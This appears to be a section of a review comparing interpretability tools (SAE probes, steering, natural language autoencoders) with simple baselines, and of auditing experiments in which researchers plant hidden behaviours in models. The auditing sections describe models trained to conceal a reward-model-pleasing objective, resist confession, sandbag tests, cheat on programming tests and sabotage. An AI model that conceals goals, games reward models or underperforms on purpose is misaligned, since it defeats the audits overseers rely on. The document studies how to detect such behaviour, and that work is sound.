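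SAE probes also appeared to do better when they used the whole text. Most of the study's probes read only the activation at the last token. When the researchers instead took each SAE feature's maximum over all the tokens, SAE probes beat the baseline nine times as often. More than half of these wins disappeared when the researchers built a stronger baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

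| What the SAE probe reads | What the baselines read | Share of datasets on which the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or all tokens | Last token or all tokens | 8.7% |

The last example concerned faulty datasets. One SAE feature was good at distinguishing AI-written text from human text, yet it responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers checked and found that the AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop. An ordinary logistic regression probe could also have pointed to this flaw, because when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it too responded most strongly to punctuation.

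One SAE result partly held up. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the original labels. On these disputed sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. But its overall accuracy was about the same, so it must have done worse on the undisputed sentences.

Tillman and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, reached a more favourable conclusion about SAE probes. They tested probes for harassment, violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews. SAE probes that used all the tokens did better than probes on raw activations. The best method was to ask the model about the passage and then probe its activations as it prepared to answer. They recommend SAE probes only when this extra run of the model isn't practical. Their raw-activation probes either read the last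 token or took each activation's maximum over all tokens, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking maxima works poorly on raw activations. A probe that learns which tokens to attend to might have narrowed the gap between raw-activation and SAE probes.

Differences in baselines may not explain the whole disagreement. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) and pointed out that some favourable and some unfavourable studies combined information across tokens. To find the cause, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with the same model, data, feature selection and classifier.

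### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for making a model bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers, and tested how well the same methods could detect concepts in text. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, it used 500 concepts taken from the published labels of SAE features. Another language model wrote 144 training examples per concept.

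For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and any answer with a zero scores 0. A method therefore can't score well by mentioning the concept in every sentence while ignoring the instruction.

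| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that trains an edit to activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both jobs) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
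| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not applicable | 0.914 |

Prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than simply subtracting one average activation from another. On detection, many methods did well, but so did a classifier that only counted words. The linear probe's AUC was 0.940 and the word-count classifier's was 0.914, so a developer who saw only the probe's score would greatly overestimate how much the activations contributed.

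The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose SAE features raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The direction that best detects a concept may therefore be a poor choice for steering.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this with a better labelling method. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched SAE features to the tags those features predicted best. On several forums, steering with the best-matched features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. The method also worked on forums and a layer not used for tuning, but prompting still did better.

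This is a substantial improvement, but it doesn't quite put SAEs level with LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts that matched a feature well, whereas the methods in AxBench had to handle whatever concepts they were given. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, which suggests the new ones were easier. The LoRA score came from the old concepts, so a fair test would train LoRA on the new ones.

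Jørgensen and Hansen also remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train models to follow prompts. This objection matters when judging how well SAEs capture a model's concepts, but not to an engineer who just wants the model to talk about baseball. Prompting has weaknesses that AxBench did not test. AxBench's instructions were ordinary requests, so the results don't show which method would work best when a user tries to override it.

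A later benchmark measured how well steering methods control the language a model replies in. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, steering with differences between average activations scored 84.5, while the same technique applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so using SAE features may not explain the whole gap.

### Detection without correction

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe can detect when a model is about to give a false answer, and whether steering along the probe's direction makes the answer true. The tests covered seven models and used 500 trivia questions. The baseline for detection was the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, adjusted for length.

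| Model | Parameters | Probe AUC | Confidence AUC | Wrong answers corrected by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0% |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0% |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0% |
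| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0% |

Confidence beat the probe in every model with at least 410 million parameters, even though the researchers reported the probe's best score across five positions in the text. The size of the gap is less certain. For Pythia-6.9B, it is 0.157 in the paper's abstract but 0.101 going by its table of results. Confidence also takes almost no extra computation, since the model already calculates the probabilities it is based on.

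Roy and colleagues argue that probes are still useful because they can raise a warning before the model writes anything. A medical chatbot could then look up a source instead of answering from memory. But the probes' AUC at that point was at most 0.663, so the warnings would often be wrong. The study also compared probes only with measures taken from the output, when the fair baseline for this use would be a classifier that reads only the question, since it could also run before the model answers.

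To steer the models, the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations at one layer, just before the answer began. They tried six strengths in each model, and none of the 42 combinations corrected any wrong answers. A direction that separates right answers from wrong ones doesn't necessarily contain the right answer, so a model that has never learned who wrote a novel can't be steered into naming the author.

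Still, a result of exactly zero corrections is suspicious. Roy and colleagues also found none when they had the model choose its words partly at random, although random variation alone should occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one. The intervention may have disrupted the answers or had a technical fault. The study is good evidence that this form of steering is unreliable, but weaker evidence that no intervention on activations could work. The researchers did not test steering at several layers or positions at once.

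*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap between reading and altering for a probe that detects deception in Qwen3-8B. Removing the 50 SAE features that best reproduced the probe's output changed 32.7% of its predictions when it was applied to the SAE's reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it was applied to the model's actual activations. The probe relied mostly on information that the SAE had left out, so those 50 features would help an engineer explain the probe's output on the reconstruction, but not an alarm it raised on the model itself.

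### Whether reconstruction and sparsity predict usefulness

Developers usually judge a new SAE design by how accurately it reconstructs activations with a given number of active features. This measure takes little compute and needs no labels, but it is a surrogate and can improve without the outcome improving, as abnormal heartbeat counts did in the CAST drug trial.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, was worse at reconstruction than two other designs but scored best on five of the eight measures. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction in every design but made most designs worse at separating concepts. Simple baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks.

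The training target explains some of this. An SAE trained to use few features at a time can activate one fewer feature on pigs by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead of "pig" and "mammal". Its reconstruction is just as good, but someone who used the second feature to detect mammals would miss every pig. The best number of active features also depends on the task. People often find an SAE easier to read when few features are active at a time, but Kantamneni and colleagues got better probes from SAEs with more active features. They also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Reconstruction improved over that period, but any improvement in probing was too small to distinguish from chance.

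The measures of usefulness need validating too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of the measures in SAEBench, and two were seriously flawed. One scores how well researchers can remove an unwanted association, such as the link between profession and gender, by deleting features. The other scores whether deleting the features for one category leaves other categories unaffected. At some settings, both scores fell as an SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a fully trained one. Matryoshka came out best on five measures, including these two, so its lead is less secure than it looked.

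The most reliable measure Chanin tested was a probing score based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, but even that could not easily distinguish variants of a single design. On several other measures, which of four similar variants scored best changed each time Chanin retrained them with a new seed. Reconstruction error gave more consistent rankings than any of the measures of usefulness, which may be one reason developers keep optimising it.

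### Weighing extra catches against extra false alarms

Even a fair comparison of AUCs doesn't show whether adding a probe is worthwhile, because that depends on how much a false alarm costs compared with a missed case. Medical statisticians combine the two in a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = true positives − false positives × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *t* is the action threshold, the lowest probability of harm at which the user would act. A company that would send a conversation to a reviewer if it had a 10% chance of being harmful will accept nine false alarms for each harmful conversation it finds, so each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a harmful conversation found. If the company would act only at 20%, perhaps because it suspends the account during the review, each false alarm counts one quarter as much.

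Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful. A text classifier catches 80 of them and raises 200 false alarms. With a probe added, the system catches 88 and raises 260 false alarms.

| System | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 80 | 200 | 80 − 200/9 = 57.8 | 80 − 200/4 = 30 |
| Text classifier and probe | 88 | 260 | 88 − 260/9 = 59.1 | 88 − 260/4 = 23 |

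The probe helps slightly at a threshold of 10% and does harm at 20%. It adds 8 catches and 60 false alarms, so 11.8% of the extra alarms are real (8/68), and it breaks even at that threshold. A company can work this out from the extra alarms alone.

The estimate is rough when there are few harmful cases. If the probe found 8 extra cases in a sample of 100, the true figure could plausibly be between 4 and 15. With 60 extra false alarms, the break-even threshold could then be between about 6% and 20%.

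The company should also try making the text classifier more sensitive. If the classifier alone could catch 88 conversations with 240 false alarms, it would beat the combined system at either threshold, and the company would not need to maintain a probe. A comparison with the classifier at its old setting would not have shown this.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Defenders of SAEs can reply that tasks with good labels favour supervised baselines, which learn from examples of the property they have to detect. A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels' post argued that even an ideal SAE might lose such a test, because a complicated property might combine hundreds of features and the SAE probes could use at most 128. The researchers also probed the same layer for every task, although the model might represent some properties more simply at a different layer. Another participant agreed that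 the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovering features, but still thought they made SAEs seem less useful for practical tasks.

*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) studied a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. For two common structures, helices and strands, supervised probes had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.82, while the best single SAE features had 0.73 and 0.51. A probe that could use all the SAE features at once recovered about 97% of the supervised probes' performance, so most of the information was in the SAE features but spread over many of them. However, a companion study found SAE features for functional patterns that a standard protein database did not list, so there were no labels for training a supervised probe to detect them.

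Claims of discovery also need a baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same punctuation problem with a logistic regression probe as with an SAE feature, once they thought of running the probe over general text. But the probe might have missed a problem that was only the second or third strongest pattern in the data, while an SAE gives investigators a list of features to check. Kantamneni and Engels also found the SAE considerably easier to use, because a public website already had descriptions of its features.

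They suggest that a benchmark with a short time limit might show an advantage for SAEs. For a fair comparison, researchers could give SAE features to one group of investigators and the best simple tools to another, then count the real problems each group finds in an hour. Audits of models with planted faults come closer to this test than any of the comparisons above.

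## Auditing experiments with planted behaviours

In an auditing experiment, researchers train a hidden trait into a model, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. The organisers know the answer, so they can mark each investigation right or wrong. If some investigators have an interpretability method and others don't, the difference in their success rates measures what the method adds. This is the field's closest equivalent to medicine's utility trials. But finding a fault is a surrogate outcome, because users benefit only if the developer then repairs the model or holds back its release.

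### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, even when users would dislike the answers.

The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes how researchers trained the model. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, and it also began to exploit the other five. They also trained it to conceal the objective.

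| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Weights, training data and SAEs | Both found the objective, after noticing SAE features related to reward-model bias |
| One | Weights and training data, but no SAEs | Found the objective by prefilling |
| One | Ordinary chat only | Did not find it |

The team without SAEs used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. They began an answer with what looked like private notes, and the model's continuation revealed the objective.

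SAEs helped two teams find the answer quickly, but they were evidently not necessary, since another team succeeded without them. The team that failed lacked the weights and the training data as well as SAEs, so its failure doesn't show which of these mattered. Four teams are also too few for a comparison. If SAEs made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a 50% chance that it was one of the two teams without SAEs.

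After the game, the researchers compared eight techniques, this time knowing the answer. SAEs and searches of the training data worked best, although a keyword search helps only someone who knows which words to try. The researchers also succeeded with a black-box technique, making the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Marks told VentureBeat, in *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, that "sometimes its simulated user will just totally spill the beans." The model had learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant.

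### Replacing the teams with AI agents

People can't play the same auditing game twice, and few organisations could recruit enough expert auditors to get a reliable average. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, therefore used AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent found the objective of Marks and colleagues' model in 13% of runs. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

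They concluded that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data by meaning were the keys to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model and failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching those documents, and an auditor who has the documents can search them directly.

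### How AuditBench works

Testing a tool on a single target model can't show whether it works in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models for *AuditBench* by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters the user, another invents citations about AI safety, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

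The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. For *transcript training*, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. For *document training*, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, and the model then behaved as the documents described.

Many of these models confessed too easily to make good targets. Sheshadri and colleagues reported at the benchmark's first release that document-trained models had confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained all the models against confession, again in two ways. In *imitation training*, the model learned to copy answers that another model had edited to remove the confession. *KTO* also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.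 After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if a classifier judges that any of them is right. It runs 16 times on each target model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

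Three of the black-box tools get the model to produce text outside its usual role: prefilling, having it write the user's messages, and *text completion*, in which it continues raw text without a conversation. Each also has a scaffolded version, in which a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs the target model on them and returns all the results. A fourth black-box tool, Petri, supplies transcripts from an automated tester.

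The white-box tools are SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which shows what word the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. One kind of steering pushes the model towards honesty, and the other towards the activations it has when a prefill invites a confession.

### What the agents found

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
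| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The best tools were all black-box, and honesty steering was much worse than having no extra tool. White-box tools did help on one of the four classes of model, judging by the average change across all five tools.

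| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Change in success with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Transcripts | Imitation | +0.9 points (33.5% to 34.4%) |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

The gains and losses almost exactly cancel. The average gain in the first row understates how well the better tools did, because it includes honesty steering, which did about 11 points worse than chat alone on those models. The other four tools must have averaged about 51%. But scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the same models, so an auditor with access to both would have had little reason to choose a white-box tool.

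The transcript-trained models with KTO were the hardest class. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows whether real models resemble this class more than the others.

In one example, a white-box tool helped the agent find a planted behaviour. A document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when someone brought up specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. SAE features related to AI governance led it to ask about the subject, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. The SAE runs would have made a persuasive demonstration if they had been reported without these comparisons.

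The scaffolded black-box tools gave the agent up to 100 answers at a time to prompts it could steer with a hint, while the SAE, logit lens and oracle tools always read activations from the same 50 generic prompts. This advantage doesn't depend on black-box access, so a white-box tool with the same kind of scaffolding might do better. AuditBench therefore compares particular tools rather than black-box and white-box methods in general.

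### Why informative tools often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool's output without an investigator agent. A language model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether the output would point an auditor towards it. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

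**Agents underused good tools.** In two thirds of the runs where the agent had plain text completion, it never used the tool. With this plain version, the agent succeeded only about 15% of the time on the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed in document-trained models. Agents also wasted prefilling by writing openings that the model would probably have chosen anyway.

**Noisy tools distracted the agents.** Honesty steering made models confess to faults they did not have, and agents spent their time investigating those faults. Agents that read Petri's transcripts tested the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and they often pursued ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation.

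**Agents failed to turn clues into the right hypothesis.** One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. SAEs showed features for the format of programming contests, which a judge who knows the answer can immediately see are relevant, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

In medical terms, these tools had some clinical validity (their output contained evidence of a known fault) but no clinical utility (they didn't help the auditor). Many interpretability papers report only validity, and AuditBench shows that developers can't assume that utility follows.

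The gap also depends on the auditor. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might use the same tools more persistently and interpret their output better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. Human auditors might have different difficulties.

### A better result for natural language autoencoders

Two months after AuditBench's release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported more encouraging results for natural language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA consists of a verbalizer, which describes the target model's activations in text, and a reconstructor, which turns the descriptions back into activations. Both start as copies of the target model, and the researchers fine-tune them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text before training them together. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as reconstruction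 improved.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested a similar concern on one natural language autoencoder (NLA), using its reconstructor as the judge. The NLA's own description matched the activation better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than a version of itself with one claim made false in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

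Unreliable descriptions can still give an auditor ideas to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often correct than specific details, and that claims repeated at several positions in the text were more likely to be true. They recommend reading NLAs this way.

The audit used the model with the hidden reward-model objective from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. The investigator was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, the agent had to do more than list the model's odd habits; it had to establish that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

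Agents with an NLA and conversation tools could find this root cause without access to the training data, something the researchers had not reliably seen agents do with earlier tools. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in either case. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the answer, and read in the NLA's output that adding chocolate was a known reward-model bias.

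NLAs did not help agents that could search only the pretraining data. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately, so the NLA distracted them more than it helped. Agents did worse when they were also given the later training data, because they focused on it and neglected the invented documents.

### Why the results differ

SAEs gave little or no benefit in either study. AuditBench did not include NLAs, so the studies don't contradict each other on any method. Several differences in design could explain why AuditBench found white-box tools disappointing while the other study found one that beat its baselines.

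Agents in the NLA study could choose which activations to read, such as those behind an answer where the model had put chocolate in a recipe. AuditBench's agents could not use an SAE or an oracle on a suspicious answer, because those tools covered only 50 fixed prompts. NLAs also state a possible explanation in plain words, which makes it easier to get from a clue to a hypothesis. SAEs in the NLA study showed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects them.

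AuditBench counts whether an agent names a behaviour, whereas the NLA study mainly measured whether the agent found the common cause of many behaviours. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of individual behaviours that agents found, so the NLA result is also unimpressive on the outcome closest to AuditBench's. But the root cause matters more to a developer who wants to repair the model, since it would explain behaviours that nobody has noticed yet.

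The NLA study also benefited from earlier work on its single target. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where previous research had found a feature for reward-model bias, and an NLA at a later layer did not mention the concept. They also changed an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rule undervalued it. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand to check the new rule, which was then kept unchanged for all the runs. These choices are reasonable, but auditors of a new model would not know the right layer in advance.

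Finally, the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so its own weights contained some knowledge of the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training bringing out knowledge that the target already had. Researchers could test whether the verbalizer's output came from its own weights or from the target's activations by giving it activations from an ordinary Haiku model on the same prompts. If it still mentioned reward-model bias, that information would be coming from its weights. The audit would still have succeeded, but a method that used fewer resources to get the information from a copy of the model might succeed as well.

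NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Auditors could train fewer NLAs by reusing each one on fine-tuned copies of its original model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that reuse noticeably harmed reconstruction only in the largest model it tested.

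*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested reuse on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. But a language model might guess the word from the hints alone, so the fair baseline is one that reads only the conversation.

### Better scores from later tools

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since reported a higher score on AuditBench in *Introspection Adapters*. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and used them to train a single adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes such models describe their own behaviour. They then attached the adapter to AuditBench's models, which it had not seen in training. Agents with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. These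 comparison figures seem to come from an earlier version of the benchmark, so the adapter has not clearly beaten the 58.0% for scaffolded text completion.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a replica of Marks and colleagues' model. With the adapter, the model's answers revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with only two without it, but never the aim of pleasing reward models. NLAs revealed this root cause but did not reveal more of the individual behaviours, so auditors might benefit from having both tools.

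Honesty steering improved even more. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) changed the steering method and the examples used to find the honesty direction. On AuditBench's document-trained models, the new tool succeeded about 83% to 91% of the time, compared with about 35% to 39% for the original tool and 42% to 44% for agents without steering. AuditBench's poor result for honesty steering was therefore specific to one implementation. The new tool roughly matches the best black-box tool on these models, but the comparison did not include the harder transcript-trained ones.

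### Opponents and innocent models

In a real audit, a model might have several odd habits, or none that matter, and this can greatly affect how well a tool works. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a contest between a team that trained models to sandbag (deliberately underperform on tests) and a team that tried to detect them. Black-box methods largely failed. Probes were more promising until the first team added distracting behaviours that caused false alarms. Training a model on one correct answer restored its full performance every time, but it also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than detecting it.

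SAEs and some other probes looked promising afterwards, when the investigators knew which models were sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that this is not strong evidence that they would have won the game. The introspection adapter's result on two of the same models is similarly weak. With the adapter, 33.0% of responses from the sandbagging models contained a claim of some form of sandbagging, as did 15.8% of those from comparable models that did not sandbag. One such claim therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging (33.0 / 15.8 ≈ 2.1).

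AuditBench would not penalise such a tool for false alarms. Every target has a planted behaviour, and an agent can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. The success rate doesn't account for the work a company would have to do to investigate all ten guesses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the harmless models. Five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the saboteurs were not trained in concealment, but larger benchmarks could also include harmless models.

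### Are planted behaviours realistic?

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be too easy to audit, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, while natural faults may have more diffuse causes. Training on documents is especially artificial, because the documents explicitly describe the model's fault. A white-box tool that detects those descriptions might find nothing in a model that learned the same behaviour gradually from thousands of examples.

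Black-box tools benefit from artificial training too. Text completion works very well on models trained on documents about the planted behaviour, probably because continuing raw text resembles that training. More realistic models might therefore be harder to audit with any tool, and it isn't clear whether black-box or interpretability tools would become less effective by a larger margin.

Shenoy and colleagues usually train the adapter on an original model and then test it on copies with newly planted behaviours. In one experiment, they planted two AuditBench behaviours before training the adapter, so that the behaviours were part of the original model, as a natural fault would be. The share of responses that described the behaviour fell from 22% to 8% for one and from 26% to 10% for the other. The adapter still did better than direct questioning, which had revealed nothing, but a developer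 who relied on the usual test would expect two or three times as many correct reports as the adapter gave here.

A planted behaviour can also be too weak. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used preregistered criteria to filter AuditBench's smaller models, based on Qwen 3 14B, by how clearly each one showed its planted behaviour, and then used seven of them. AuditBench's main results use the larger Llama models, which all showed their behaviours more than the untrained model did. But anyone using the smaller models should check them this way first, because it is unfair to penalise an auditor for missing a behaviour that the model hardly has.

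Researchers can also test methods on natural behaviours they have already discovered. Kane and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code it could not have run. An earlier search had needed a very large number of prompts to find this behaviour. Kane and colleagues trained a small, random part of an adapter on examples of it, on the theory that a model learns more easily what it already tends to do. Training only 5% of the adapter's weights produced 64% of the level of false claims that training all of them did. For angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found, the figure was 0%.

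The method requires an auditor to suspect a particular behaviour, and Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. Still, natural faults like this one could also serve as targets for interpretability tools, although investigators may have read about them and nobody knows what other faults the model has. Nobody had a full list of Claude Opus 4.6's faults when Anthropic used NLAs to audit it, so that audit can't show what share of them the NLAs found.

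### Why 896 runs are fewer than they seem

The 896 runs with a tool include 64 on each behaviour. Repeated runs on one behaviour make the success rate for that behaviour more precise, but they don't show how the tool would do on others, so the runs can't be treated as independent when estimating its success across behaviours. If they were all independent, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of only 1.7 percentage points.

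Effects vary widely between behaviours. Petri's transcripts raised the number of successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64 on the models that defer to users' mistakes, but lowered it from 60 to 37 on those that care strongly about animal welfare. Petri might have come out ahead if the experiment had included a few more behaviours where its transcripts help.

Suppose that a tool's effect varies across behaviours with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 14 behaviours, the average effect would have a standard error of 20/√14 ≈ 5.3 points. The 6.7-point gain from white-box tools on one class of model could then easily be due to the choice of behaviours. The 22.5-point gain from scaffolded text completion would be much harder to explain that way. To make the estimates more reliable, researchers would need more behaviours, and preferably more base models, rather than more runs.

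The models can also contain mistakes. In an earlier version of AuditBench, the KTO models often wrote an imaginary reply from the user after their own answer. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to the training data, where about 11% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The success rate with chat alone fell only slightly, from about 37% to 35.5%, but the results for a tool that reacted to the imaginary replies could have changed much more.

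### Tuning a tool to the test

Anyone can download AuditBench's models and look up the behaviours planted in them. This makes the results easy to check, but it also lets developers try many versions of a tool and report the best. If a tool improves from 37% to 87%, you can't tell from the published scores whether it has become much better at finding hidden behaviours in general or only at finding these 14.

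AuditBench's own tools have a mild form of this problem. The researchers tuned them on 12 of the models, covering six behaviours, all with imitation training. The 12 included the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, on which SAEs made such a difference, and six of the 14 models in the only class where white-box tools clearly helped. Tuning probably doesn't fully explain that benefit, because the other six models used for tuning were transcript-trained, and white-box tools hardly helped in that class. But results for the remaining eight behaviours would be a better guide to how the tools perform on new ones.

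Bricken and colleagues also developed and tested their agent on the same game, and they warn that its success there may not be representative. Organisers could avoid this problem by keeping some models secret, planting behaviours in them that differ from the published ones, and running each submitted tool on them once. They could also include a few models with no planted behaviour, so that a tool that makes every model seem to have one would score badly.

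## Experiments with people who use explanations

AuditBench measured whether a tool helps AI agents find faults, but researchers design most explanation methods for people, such as an engineer deciding whether to release a model or a doctor deciding whether to accept its diagnosis. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people a task, randomly choose who sees explanations, and score everyone's decisions against known answers.

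The comparison group should also see the model's prediction. If one group works alone while the other gets a prediction and an explanation, the prediction could account for the whole improvement. Some studies instead show each person the case, then the prediction, then the explanation. This design needs fewer people, but they may do better at the last step only because they have had longer to think.

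### Three outcomes that can move apart

An explanation might help someone predict what the model will do, notice when it is wrong, or make a better final decision, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which people understood a model's reasoning much better after reading a written version of a standard explanation, but agreed with its decisions just as often as before.

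Noticing errors and deciding well are also different, as a simple formula shows:

final accuracy = *a* × (share of correct predictions people accept) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong predictions people correct)

Here *a* is the model's own accuracy. Suppose explanations make people more trusting, so they accept 95% of correct predictions instead of 90%, but fix only 20% of wrong ones instead of 50%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, their final accuracy rises from 86% to 87.5%. With a model that is right 60% of the time, it falls from 74% to 65%. Following a model when it is wrong is called over-reliance, and researchers can miss it if they report only final accuracy with a good model.

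*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has this problem in an extreme form. The researchers tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so a participant who accepted all of it would have got a perfect score. They acknowledge this limitation and recommend that later studies include incorrect advice.

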